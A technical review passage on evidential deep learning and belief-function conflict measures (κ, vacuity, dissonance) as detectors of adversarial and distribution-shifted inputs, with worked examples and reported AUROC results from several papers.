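Philippe Smets built his transferable belief model around leaving the conflict on the empty set. He argues that rescaling hides conflict and gives two reasons against it. His first reason is that new evidence should never raise a class's plausibility, which he defines as the most support the class could still receive. In the example, the source for b gives a plausibility of 0.2 to class a. Smets's rule keeps it at 0.2 after combination, while Dempster's rule raises it to 0.556. Smets admits that this argument depends on his definition of plausibility. His second reason is that updating a random mixture of two belief functions should give the same mixture of the updated ones, and he proves that rescaling breaks this property.

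Mass on the empty set can also mean that the true answer isn't on the list of possible answers. Smets allows for this when whoever drew up the list failed to think of some possibilities. This happens when a digit classifier is shown a letter, so his rule is attractive for detecting shifted inputs. However, the mass alone doesn't show whether a class is missing or a source is faulty, and adding more sources never reduces it.

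Yager's rule moves the conflict to the full set, where it counts as ignorance. A system that abstains when ignorance is high would then also abstain on conflicting inputs, without a separate alarm. However, a mass of 0.68 on the full set could come from two sources that conflict or from two that provide little evidence. The order of combination also matters. With the three sources from earlier, two for a and one for b, each with 0.8 on its class, combining an opposed pair first gives a final belief of 0.704 in a, while combining the two that agree first gives 0.192. To avoid this, one can combine all the sources by Smets's rule and move the conflict to the full set once at the end, which gives 0.192 in any order.

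Proportional redistribution returns each piece of conflict to the classes that caused it, in proportion to their masses. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* recommends a version called PCR5, and Martin describes a closely related rule, PCR6. In Zadeh's example the rule gives meningitis and concussion almost 0.5 each and the tumour 0.0003, which is much closer to common sense. But as with Dempster's rule, the result doesn't show how much conflict there was.

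The combination rule doesn't change the conflict between the original sources, so a builder can choose the rule for the quality of its answers and compute the conflict measure separately. For two EDL outputs, the safest default is to record κ, each source's self-conflict and both vacuities, because a program can later compute the corrected κ from these values. Methods that compare several views or altered copies of an input, such as C-EDL, define their own scores, which can be tested on the same pairs.

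| Use | Measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking inputs by the clash between two committed sources | κ, with each source's self-conflict as a baseline | Ambiguous ordinary inputs score high |
| Adding up conflict over many sources | Weight of conflict | One extreme pair dominates, and κ = 1 gives infinity |
| Comparing sources with similar vacuity | Jousselme's distance | Treats a source that has lost its evidence as opposed |
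| Deciding whether to combine two sources | Liu's two numbers | Sources that favour the same class with unequal strength can fail |
| Checking that some class fits all the evidence | Strong conflict κ_π | Includes ambiguity within each source |
| Separating disagreement from ambiguity | Daniel's external and internal conflict | The external part jumps at the uniform level 1/K |
| Finding mixed evidence in a single output | Daniel's internal conflict | Cannot reveal a source that is confidently wrong |

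## Deciding which signal an attacked or shifted input should raise

A single evidential network can give two warning signals about an input. Vacuity is high when the network outputs little evidence, and dissonance is high when it outputs similar amounts of evidence for different classes. Before choosing a threshold, a builder has to know which signal a tampered or unfamiliar input is likely to raise, though some attacks raise neither.

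### Computing dissonance

Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, defined dissonance as one of several properties of an opinion in subjective logic. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, give the formula for a network's output, with b for the belief in each class:

$$\mathrm{diss}=\sum_i b_i\,\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j\,\mathrm{Bal}(b_i,b_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} b_j},\qquad \mathrm{Bal}(b_i,b_j)=1-\frac{|b_i-b_j|}{b_i+b_j}.$$

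The balance term, Bal, is 1 when two classes have equal belief and 0 when only one of them has any. For each class, the fraction averages its balance with the other classes, weighted by their belief. The formula then adds these averages, weighted by each class's own belief. If no class has any belief, dissonance is 0 by convention. If only one class has belief, its fraction becomes 0/0, and code needs a rule for this case. The sensible value is again 0, since no other class has any belief to conflict with it.

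With three classes, the formula gives:

| Evidence | Vacuity | Dissonance | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.333 |
| (20, 20, 0) | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.488 |
| (40, 0, 0) | 0.070 | 0 | 0.953 |

Dissonance can't exceed the total belief, because each average is at most 1. The total belief is 1 minus the vacuity, so vacuity and dissonance sum to at most 1, as Zhao and colleagues prove. An output with high dissonance must therefore contain a lot of evidence.

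When only two classes have evidence, dissonance is simply twice the smaller belief, or twice Daniel's internal conflict. In that case it also has an exact relation to the largest probability:

$$1-\hat p_{\max}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{diss}+\Big(1-\tfrac1K\Big)u.$$

A plain confidence score therefore responds to both dissonance and vacuity, but it adds their effects together. For example, evidence of (20, 20, 0) and evidence of (0.91, 0, 0) both give a largest probability of 0.488. The first has a dissonance of 0.930 and a vacuity of 0.070, while the second has a dissonance of 0 and a vacuity of 0.767. Measuring the two separately helps a detector only if attacked or shifted inputs mix them differently from ordinary uncertain inputs.

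Other scores also separate the cases, though less sharply. One is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the entropy that comes from not knowing the class probabilities. As a share of the maximum entropy, it is 0.24 for an unfamiliar input with evidence (0, 0, 0) and 0.014 for a conflicting one with evidence (20, 20, 20), so it ranks them in the same order as vacuity does. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they argue that epistemic uncertainty can't distinguish the two because it is low for both.

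### How an attack moves the evidence

An unfamiliar input, such as a letter given to a digit classifier, should produce little evidence for any class because it has few of the features the network learned. An ambiguous input, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, should produce evidence for both classes because it has features of each.

An adversarial input is harder to predict, because the attacker decides where it ends up. To change the answer, the attack has to make the evidence for a wrong class overtake the evidence for the right one. At the crossing the two amounts are equal. If the total evidence stays high along the way, dissonance peaks there. Here is an invented path for an input whose true class is a:

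| Stage | Evidence for a, b, c | Vacuity | Dissonance | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (40, 2, 0) | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.911, for a |
| Partway | (25, 10, 0) | 0.079 | 0.526 | 0.684, for a |
| Just past the boundary | (18, 20, 0) | 0.073 | 0.878 | 0.512, for b |
| Pushed further | (8, 30, 0) | 0.073 | 0.390 | 0.756, for b |
| Pushed furthest | (1, 40, 0) | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.932, for b |

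An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves evidence for two classes and a dissonance of 0.878. If the attack continues, it removes the evidence for a and adds evidence for b. By the last row, the output is more confident and less dissonant than it was for the untouched input, so any dissonance threshold that flags the attack also flags the original. Vacuity hardly changes at any stage.

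The network could also lose its evidence for a before it gains any for b. For example, evidence of (0.5, 1, 0) has a vacuity of 0.667 and a dissonance of only 0.222. Which route an attack takes depends on how training shaped the evidence between the classes. A builder can find out only by recording the full evidence vector at several attack strengths.

On either route, the two leading classes are nearly tied at the boundary, so the largest probability can't be much above 0.5. A plain confidence score would therefore flag an attack that stops there too. Dissonance also shows that the tie involves strong evidence, but the same is true of an ambiguous ordinary input.

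Training can also limit how much an attack changes the evidence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that searches for the small change to each training image that distorts the Dirichlet parameters most, then penalises the difference between the resulting parameters and those of the clean image. If this works, an attacked image keeps roughly the same evidence as the original, so the attack produces neither an error nor a conflict to detect.

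### Unfamiliar and misclassified inputs in experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested the two signals separately on graph data, where each item is a node linked to others, as papers are linked by citations. The network is trained on a few labeled nodes and classifies the rest. To create shifted inputs, the researchers left one to four classes out of training and checked whether each uncertainty score ranked nodes from those classes above other nodes. They also checked whether the scores ranked misclassified nodes above correctly classified ones.

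Vacuity was expected to need extra supervision, so training included a target for the evidence of every node, computed from the node's distance to the labelled nodes. Each labelled node contributes evidence for its own class, and the contribution shrinks as the number of links between the two nodes grows. The target therefore has high vacuity for a node far from every labelled node and high dissonance for a node between two classes.

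The AUROC values for detecting nodes from the omitted classes were:

| Dataset | Vacuity, plain EDL | Vacuity, with distance targets | Dissonance, with distance targets | Entropy, softmax network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.845 | 0.876 | 0.755 | 0.807 |
| Citeseer | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.552 | 0.708 |
| Pubmed | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.634 | 0.934 | 0.764 | 0.844 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.532 | 0.823 | 0.766 | 0.740 |
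| Coauthor Physics | 0.882 | 0.913 | 0.876 | 0.891 |

Vacuity was the best score on all six datasets with the distance targets. Without them, it did worse than the entropy of an ordinary softmax network on three datasets, and it was close to chance on Amazon Computer. Removing only the distance targets on Amazon Photo lowered the AUROC of vacuity from 0.934 to 0.640. Dissonance barely changed, at 0.764 with the targets and 0.775 without.

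The network learned from the distance targets to assign little evidence to unfamiliar nodes, and those targets require a graph, which a photograph doesn't come with. Vacuity probably succeeds partly because of the distances themselves, since nodes from an omitted class tend to be far from labelled nodes of other classes.

Dissonance did best at finding misclassified nodes. Its AUROC on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed was 0.824, 0.740 and 0.733, against 0.706, 0.654 and 0.641 for vacuity and 0.777, 0.700 and 0.707 for the entropy of the same network's probabilities. In the more demanding comparison, with the entropy of a softmax network (0.796, 0.714 and 0.685), dissonance led by 0.026 to 0.048. For plain EDL, the lead over the softmax network was only 0.005 to 0.022. These results are evidence that dissonance can be more useful than entropy, but the advantage is small and the misclassified nodes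 had not been attacked.

Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, found the same division of labour in images. Their method, WENN, trains an evidential classifier together with a generator, a second network that produces artificial images. The classifier's loss rewards high vacuity on the generated images and accuracy on the real ones. The generated images look nothing like the real data early in training but come much closer later, so the classifier is trained on both obviously unfamiliar inputs and borderline ones.

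Before the joint training, the evidential classifier gave arbitrary inputs a vacuity of only about 0.2. After joint training on five CIFAR-10 classes, Hu and colleagues' classifier gave high vacuity to images from the other five. Even misclassified images from the familiar classes had very low vacuity, but their dissonance was high. The classifier had enough evidence, but that evidence supported more than one class.

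A separate test used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred other classes, as the shifted data. WENN's vacuity had an AUROC of 0.995, and the entropy of its probabilities had 0.986, so most of the gain came from the training and little from the choice of vacuity. The largest softmax probability of an ordinary network, the most basic confidence score, had an AUROC of 0.863, well above the 0.750 of a standard evidential network's entropy.

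The 0.995 warrants caution because Hu and colleagues tuned the settings with detection performance in mind. It is also far higher than the results of a later comparison, discussed below, in which none of eight other methods scored above 0.907 on the same two datasets. The networks differed, so the scores don't contradict each other, but one this much higher needs independent replication.

When Hu and colleagues increased the strength of a fast gradient sign method attack from 0 to 0.5, WENN's accuracy immediately fell to chance and its entropy rose to the maximum. A system that can abstain needs entropy to rise like this when accuracy falls. But they plotted only accuracy and entropy, so their experiment, like Sensoy and colleagues' early tests, can't show whether the evidence disappeared or conflicted.

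### What it costs to make vacuity rise under attack

In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100 with different weights on the penalty for misleading evidence, then measured vacuity under fast gradient sign method attacks of increasing strength. Without the penalty, accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, but vacuity stayed low. With a larger penalty, vacuity rose as the attack grew stronger, which is what a detector needs, but the larger penalty also reduced accuracy.

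Vacuity was low without the penalty, so attacked images still produced plenty of evidence. It could have been strong evidence for one wrong class, as in the last row of the invented path, or conflicting evidence for several classes, which would raise dissonance. The plots show only accuracy and vacuity, so they can't distinguish these cases either.

Accuracy falls because the training signal in an evidential network passes through the function that converts raw outputs to evidence, and the slope of all the usual functions approaches zero as the evidence does. For example, with three classes, an exponential conversion and the logarithmic loss that Pandey and colleagues used, the loss changes at a rate of −0.333 as the raw output for the true class rises if each class has evidence of 1. If each class has evidence of 0.01, the rate is −0.0066, about one-fiftieth as large. For a softmax network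 with equal outputs, the rate would be −0.667 in both cases.

An image with almost no evidence for any class is therefore almost impossible to learn from, even though its label is available. The penalty makes this worse by pushing evidence down. In a demonstration by Pandey and colleagues, a softmax network trained on only four handwritten digits soon classified all four correctly. An evidential network trained without the penalty got two right, and its evidence for the other two fell to zero and stayed there.

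With a penalty weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-100, the standard evidential network's accuracy was 34.3%, compared with about 76% for a network with the same exponential conversion in the same paper's main comparison. The network with 34.3% accuracy gave nearly uniform probabilities for many test images. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was only 1.6% because its low confidence matched its low accuracy. Tuning the penalty on calibration alone could produce such a network.

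Pandey and colleagues add a term that raises the raw output for the true class while that output is negative. Its strength equals the vacuity, so it is strongest for images with no evidence and fades as evidence accumulates. At a penalty weight of 1.0, the term restored accuracy to about 70%, but the network became underconfident, with a calibration error of 26.4%. The term also made it possible to train on attacked images, from which the standard evidential network had learned little.

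The remedy also improved the detection of shifted inputs. With five labelled training images per CIFAR-100 class, it raised the AUROC against photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) from 0.633 to 0.882. The score in that test was 1 minus the largest probability, so the improvement shows that better training helps a plain confidence score but doesn't show that vacuity or dissonance would do better.

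The same trade-off exists outside classification. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues report in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020) that, for networks that predict a number, removing the evidence penalty gives overconfident estimates and too strong a penalty inflates the uncertainty. A detector's builder should therefore consider accuracy and coverage on both ordinary and attacked inputs when choosing the penalty's weight.

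### Why evidence doesn't fall far from the training data

Standard EDL has a deeper difficulty with shifted inputs than a badly chosen penalty. Shen and colleagues had already shown that for many losses the ideal output is α = 1 + ν·η(x), where η(x) holds the true class probabilities and ν is the reciprocal of the penalty weight. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, reach the same formula by treating EDL as approximate Bayesian inference. The class probabilities sum to 1, so the total evidence is ν for every input and the vacuity is always

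$$u=\frac{K}{K+\nu}.$$

With ten classes and ν = 10, an ideal network has a vacuity of 0.5 on every training image, whether clear, ambiguous or rare. The formula does not depend on how many training images resemble the input. If the network generalises this constant to a shifted input, it will assign that input as much evidence as any other. Any rise in vacuity on such inputs comes from how the network happens to extrapolate.

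Under this formula, dissonance also responds to ambiguity. An image that is equally likely to belong to two classes has an ideal evidence of ν/2 for each, which gives a dissonance of ν/(K+ν), or 0.5 in the example. An unambiguous image has a dissonance of 0. But in a network that fits its target perfectly, the total evidence is constant, so the predicted probabilities determine the dissonance, and it adds no information to them. Real networks don't fit their targets perfectly, and any information dissonance adds in practice comes from those errors.

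Carlotti and colleagues' solution is to make the amount of evidence depend on the training data. They train an ordinary classifier for the class probabilities p(x) and, separately, a density estimator d(x), a model of how common inputs like x are. With n training items, the output is

$$\alpha = 1+n\,d(x)\,p(x).$$

The product n·d(x) approximates the number of training items near x. Suppose there are three classes, and a familiar but ambiguous input has a product of 60 and probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its evidence is then (30, 30, 0), which gives a vacuity of 0.048 and a dissonance of 0.952. An unfamiliar input with the same probabilities and a product of 0.01 has a vacuity of 0.997 and a dissonance of 0.003. By construction, ambiguity in a familiar input raises dissonance, while unfamiliarity raises vacuity.

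The table below shows the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over four runs except in the last row. The Brier score here is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities on shifted images and a uniform distribution. With ten classes, it is 0 for a uniform prediction and 0.9 for complete certainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The density-aware method is from an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024).

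| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Brier, CIFAR-100 | Brier, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EDL | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
| Density-aware EDL | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.409 | 0.384 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.522 | 0.420 |
| Density-informed EDL | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Density-informed EDL without the density | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.695 | 0.641 |

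Standard EDL had the lowest Brier scores of all, meaning that its predictions on shifted images were close to uniform. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the scores to these uninformative predictions, which don't fit their description of standard EDL as overconfident on shifted inputs. It was also unsure about many ordinary images, on which its accuracy averaged 75% and varied widely between runs. Overconfidence follows from their theory for a network that fits its target well, but this one seems to have failed in the opposite way, more like the over-penalised networks in Pandey and colleagues' study. With either failure, a detector gives similar scores to ordinary and shifted inputs.

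The last row of the table confirms the theory more directly. Without the density estimate, every input has the same total evidence, and detection is at chance. When another test kept the density estimate and removed the classifier, accuracy dropped to 10%, but the AUROC stayed at 0.900 and 0.969. All the detection came from the density estimate, so a builder could use it as an alarm alongside any classifier, evidential or not.

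Density can fail to separate shifted inputs from ordinary ones, and it may miss attacked inputs too. On spectra from a telescope survey, with galaxies and quasars as the ordinary classes and stars as the shifted inputs, density-informed EDL had an AUROC of 0.679, below the deep ensemble's 0.743. Carlotti and colleagues attribute this to the small training set and the features that stars share with the other two classes. They tested only shifted inputs, not attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 they estimate density from the classifier's internal features, and an attack changes those features along with the predicted class, so an attacked image whose features closely resemble those of the wrong class would look like a familiar member of that class.

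*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) instead derives a new training loss and adds a layer that compares each input with one stored prototype per class. Together, these keep the evidence for all classes from growing excessively. The paper reports better detection of shifted inputs than earlier evidential methods.

### When dissonance should help, and its false alarms

Dissonance is a reasonable score for detecting attacks that make the smallest change needed to alter the answer, provided that the network still produces substantial evidence near the decision boundary. It also detects ordinary inputs that the network is likely to misclassify well. There is little reason to expect it to detect unfamiliar inputs. Vacuity is the natural score for those, once training or a density estimate has made evidence scarce away from the data. Neither score will detect an attack that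 produces strong evidence for a single wrong class. An attacker who knows the detector can aim for that outcome or target the uncertainty score itself.

Ambiguous ordinary inputs will cause false alarms at any useful threshold. In *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), a photograph with features of both a cat and a dog had a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. A threshold of 0.65 would catch the invented attack just past the boundary, which has a dissonance of 0.878, but it would also flag this photograph. The same paper reports a dissonance of 0.71 and a vacuity of 0.37 for a brain scan from an Alzheimer's dataset. Their sum, 1.08, is impossible under the standard formula, so a threshold set on one paper's scale may not apply to another's.

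Attacks are usually rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 ordinary inputs and 10 attacked ones, and 5% of the ordinary inputs are ambiguous enough to exceed the detector's threshold. Even if the detector catches every attack, 50 of its 60 alarms are false. Abstaining on those 50 may still be sensible, since the network is likely to get many of them wrong, but an operator who investigates each alarm as tampering will mostly find ambiguous photographs that no one has altered.

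A second source can separate the two cases. Suppose an attack moves one network's evidence from (40, 2, 0) to (1, 40, 0) while a second network still outputs (40, 2, 0) for the same image. Each output has a dissonance below 0.1, but the conflict mass κ between them is 0.81. This works only if the second network resists the attack. If it also outputs (1, 40, 0), κ is 0.04 and both networks predict the wrong class.

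## Taking the sources from the features inside one network

A conflict detector needs at least two sources, but they can all come from one network. Denœux interprets logistic regression as having one mass function per feature. This interpretation also applies to the last layer of an ordinary neural classifier, which is a logistic regression on the features the network has learned. A builder can therefore calculate κ for a classifier that someone else has trained, using only the features and the last layer's coefficients.

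### From features to a probability

Take two classes, a and b, and J features. Feature j has the value φⱼ(x) for an input x and a coefficient βⱼ from training. Its weight of evidence is

$$w_j=\beta_j\,\phi_j(x)+\alpha_j,$$

where αⱼ is the feature's share of the bias β₀, the constant that the last layer adds to its sum. A positive weight supports a and a negative one supports b. A weight of size w puts a mass of 1 − e⁻ʷ on the class it supports and leaves e⁻ʷ on the full set. A weight of 1.61, for example, gives a mass of 0.8, and a weight of 0 gives complete ignorance.

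When two features support the same class, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses on the full set, so their weights add. Write w⁺ for the total weight of the features that support a and w⁻ for the total that support b. Only two mass functions then remain to combine, one with 1 − e^(−w⁺) on a and one with 1 − e^(−w⁻) on b. Their conflict mass is

$$\kappa=\big(1-e^{-w^+}\big)\big(1-e^{-w^-}\big).$$

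After the combination, the plausibility of a is the share of belief that the evidence for b leaves open:

$$\mathrm{Pl}(a)=\frac{e^{-w^-}}{1-\kappa},\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(b)=\frac{e^{-w^+}}{1-\kappa}.$$

Dividing Pl(a) by the sum of the two plausibilities cancels 1 − κ and gives

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{-w^-}}{e^{-w^-}+e^{-w^+}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^+-w^-)}}.$$

The difference w⁺ − w⁻ is the sum of all the weights, which is the raw output of the last layer. The formula is therefore the same as that of logistic regression.

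The full results for two inputs with the same difference are:

| | w⁺ = 4, w⁻ = 0 | w⁺ = 9, w⁻ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| κ | 0 | 0.993 |
| Combined mass on a | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Combined mass on b | 0 | 0.018 |
| Combined mass on the full set | 0.018 | 0.0001 |

No feature of the first input supports b. The second has features that on their own would make b almost certain. Even the combined masses hardly differ between the two inputs, so a detector has to compute κ from the two totals.

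Denœux illustrates the decomposition with data on 462 South African men, 160 of whom had had a heart attack, using only age and LDL cholesterol as features. Age supports "heart attack" above about 50 and opposes it below that, and the turning point for cholesterol is about 6.87. A man near both turning points gets a probability near 0.5 with high ignorance, because neither feature supports either class. A young man with very high cholesterol also gets a probability near 0.5, but with high conflict, because his age and cholesterol support opposite classes.

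He also tried a decision rule that answers only when the belief in one class is at least the plausibility of the other. It cut errors from 31.4% to 12.0% of all cases by leaving 42.2% undecided. But this rule abstains because of ignorance, not conflict. Totals of 0.1 and 0 give the same probability as totals of 5 and 4.9, which is 0.525, but the rule abstains on the first pair and answers on the second, where κ is 0.986. A system meant to abstain on conflicting inputs needs a separate threshold on κ.

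### Dividing the bias among the features

Training determines the bias β₀ but not how to divide it among the features. Any shares αⱼ that sum to β₀ give the same probabilities, and they can give completely different conflict. Suppose the products βⱼφⱼ of two features are 3 and −1 and the bias is 2:

| Shares of the bias | Weights | Probability of a | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.982 | 0 |
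| 2 and 0 | 5 and −1 | 0.982 | 0.628 |
| 6 and −4 | 9 and −5 | 0.982 | 0.993 |

So the two inputs in the earlier example could be the same input to the same classifier, with the bias divided differently.

Denœux settles the matter with the least commitment principle, which prefers the least informative mass function that fits what is known. He chooses the shares that minimise the sum of squared weights over the training data. If every feature has an average of zero, the result is an equal split, β₀/J for each. For features with other averages μⱼ, the solution is

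$$\alpha_j=\frac1J\Big(\beta_0+\sum_q \beta_q\mu_q\Big)-\beta_j\mu_j.$$

In effect, each feature counts as evidence only to the extent that it differs from its training average, and all features share the remaining constant equally. This is a sensible convention, but κ values from studies that divide the bias differently aren't comparable, and they may even rank the same inputs differently.

The coefficients can cause a similar problem. Two identical features with coefficients 5 and −4 together contribute as much to the raw output as one feature with a coefficient of 1. When the feature's value is 1 and there is no bias, the pair has totals of 5 and 4 and a κ of 0.975, while the single feature has no conflict. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared coefficients, discourages such cancelling pairs. Denœux interprets it as a rough way to apply the least commitment principle. Someone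 training the classifier can use it as an easy way to avoid conflict that comes only from redundant features.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, each feature has a separate weight for every class. A positive weight supports that class, and a negative weight supports the set of all other classes. The classifier can therefore assign mass to sets such as "car or van", which the usual EDL output can't represent. The coefficients also become ambiguous, because adding the same number to a feature's coefficients for all classes leaves the probabilities unchanged. Denœux resolves this by subtracting each feature's average coefficient across the classes.

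Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, calculate κ by pooling all the support for classes into one mass function and all the opposition into another. With w⁺ₖ and w⁻ₖ for the totals for and against class k,

$$\kappa=\sum_k \frac{e^{w_k^+}-1}{\sum_l e^{w_l^+}-K+1}\left(1-\frac{e^{-w_k^-}}{1-\prod_l\big(1-e^{-w_l^-}\big)}\right).$$

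The fraction before the bracket is the pooled support for class k, and the bracket measures how far the pooled opposition rules k out. The formula avoids listing every set of classes, which would be impossible for a language model with tens of thousands of possible outputs.

However, κ misses some of the conflict. Suppose one feature has weights (4, −2, −2) for three classes and another has (−2, 4, −2). They support different classes, and κ is 0.487. But Dempster's rule also rescales when the support is pooled, and that step has already discarded a conflict of 0.964 between the mass for the first class and the mass for the second. Combining all the weights without rescaling gives a conflict of 0.995. Anyone building a detector should choose between κ and this unrescaled conflict before comparing results with other people's.

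### Why κ saturates

The last layer of an image classifier often has hundreds of features. Each may contribute little, but w⁺ and w⁻ are sums, so both can become large. Here is κ for two classes when each feature has a weight of 0.05 and half of them support each class:

| Features | w⁺ and w⁻ | κ | Weight of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.843 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 0.99999 | 11.81 |
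| 1,000 | 25 | almost exactly 1 | 24.31 |

With 500 features, ordinary inputs may well have a κ above 0.999, so a value that would be alarming between two sensors is not very informative here. Rounding makes this worse, because in single precision (the usual number format for neural networks) κ becomes exactly 1 once both totals exceed about 17. All such inputs then tie, which removes the ranking that AUROC measures.

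The weight of conflict, −ln(1 − κ), preserves the ranking if the program computes it directly from the totals:

$$-\ln(1-\kappa)=-\ln\!\big(e^{-w^+}+e^{-w^-}-e^{-w^+-w^-}\big).$$

The conflict never exceeds the smaller of the two total weights and is never more than 0.7 below it. In a large network, ranking inputs by conflict is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by that smaller total.

That total also depends on how strong the features are. If the bias is zero and every feature doubles, totals of 2 for the winning class and 1 against it become 4 and 2. κ rises from 0.55 to 0.85, although the share of the weight opposing the winning class stays at a third. An unfamiliar input that activates all the features weakly can therefore have less conflict than an ordinary one. An attack that adds support for a wrong class without removing support for the right one should raise κ, so feature-level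 conflict looks better suited to detecting attacks than shifted inputs.

### Tests on attacked and shifted inputs

Denœux didn't test κ as a detector of bad inputs. Huang and colleagues used it to find wrong answers from large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. These models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Huang and colleagues scored each answer by the highest κ among its tokens. The AUROC was 0.59, 0.67 and 0.58 on three models. Answer length was the best of the other scores available from a single run, at 0.55, 0.57 and 0.51. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed gave 0.65, 0.66 and 0.68.

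These results are weak. A longer answer also has more tokens from which to take the highest κ, so length may explain part of κ's small lead. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method could also detect adversarial and shifted inputs, but they didn't test this.

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, provides a direct test. It computes the same conflict along with an ignorance score, the sum of e^(−w⁻ₖ) over the classes. The score is high when few features count against any class. It leaves out the support for a class, so it isn't the mass on the full set.

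The experiment closest to an ordinary classifier uses LeNet, a small image network, trained on handwritten digits or on German traffic signs. The attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the shifted inputs are pictures of clothing. The AUROC values were:

| Test | Conflict | Ignorance | EDL | Dropout, 100 runs | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked digits | 0.935 | 0.701 | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
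| Attacked traffic signs | 0.962 | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Clothing, digit network | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.802 | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Clothing, traffic-sign network | 0.944 | 0.995 | 0.802 | 0.907 | 0.969 |

Conflict detected attacked images better than ignorance did, but ignorance was better at detecting unfamiliar ones, as the arithmetic above suggests. Conflict from a single network also came close to an ensemble of five. This is the best evidence so far that feature-level conflict detects attacks. But the comparison leaves out the largest softmax probability of the same LeNet, so it can't show whether conflict detects anything that plain confidence would miss. The attack was also simple and wasn't designed to keep κ low.

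The larger experiments cover four vision-language models with up to 8 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. Two attacks altered the images so that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, represented them as differently as possible from the originals. The shifted images were blurred, noisy or pixelated, or imitated an artistic style. Predictive entropy measures the spread of the token probabilities, and HiddenDetect is an existing detector that uses the model's internal states. The AUROC values, averaged over the four smaller models, were:

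| Score | Attacked, smaller models | Attacked, 72B model | Shifted, smaller models | Shifted, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.836 | 0.759 | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| Ignorance | 0.861 | 0.665 | 0.948 | 0.714 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.674 | 0.766 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.678 | 0.823 | 0.694 | 0.613 |

On the smaller models, both evidential scores are far ahead. On the largest model, conflict is slightly behind plain entropy for attacked images and only 0.017 ahead for shifted ones. Huang and colleagues describe the results on the largest model as largely consistent with the others, but that is hard to accept for these two kinds of images.

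There is another reason to be cautious about the high values on the smaller models. The AUROC here measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Every image in the attacked column had been attacked, so the AUROC doesn't measure how well the score separates attacked images from ordinary ones, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The right answer was also always "yes", because the model was asked whether each attacked image showed its true label and whether each shifted image matched a correct caption. A score that was simply higher when the model answered "no" would have an AUROC near 1, even if it didn't measure uncertainty. This might be why ignorance reached 0.999 on one model in both tests.

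Huang and colleagues omit the bias used in Denœux's method, which is harmless because it is close to zero in these models. But they also subtract each feature's average over the tokens of the current answer, whereas Denœux subtracts its average over the training data. In a one-token answer, that average is the feature itself. Their published formula then reduces each weight to the feature's value times the average coefficient for the class, and the feature's own coefficient drops out. The score may still be useful, but it no longer measures conflict between the pieces of evidence that produced the output. For a classifier, the averages should come from the training data.

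### Networks with explicit belief-function layers

The methods above interpret an ordinarily trained network in terms of mass functions. Other networks compute mass functions explicitly and are trained with them as part of the computation. An early one, introduced by Denœux in 2000, stores a set of prototypes, typical points for the classes. Each prototype supplies a mass function that depends on its distance from the input. A nearby prototype assigns most of its mass to single classes, while a distant one leaves nearly all of it on the full set of classes. Dempster's rule combines these mass functions, and training adjusts the whole system to reduce its errors.

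Because the evidence depends on distance to the prototypes, conflict and ignorance occur in different regions of the feature space. If an input lies close to two prototypes of different classes and each gives its own class a mass of 0.8, κ is 0.64. If the input is so far away that each gives only 0.05, κ is 0.0025 and the combined mass on the full set is 0.905. Unlike the last layer of an ordinary classifier, a prototype layer can't produce strong evidence far from all its prototypes. But like a density estimate, it can miss an attack that moves a deep network's features close to those of the wrong class.

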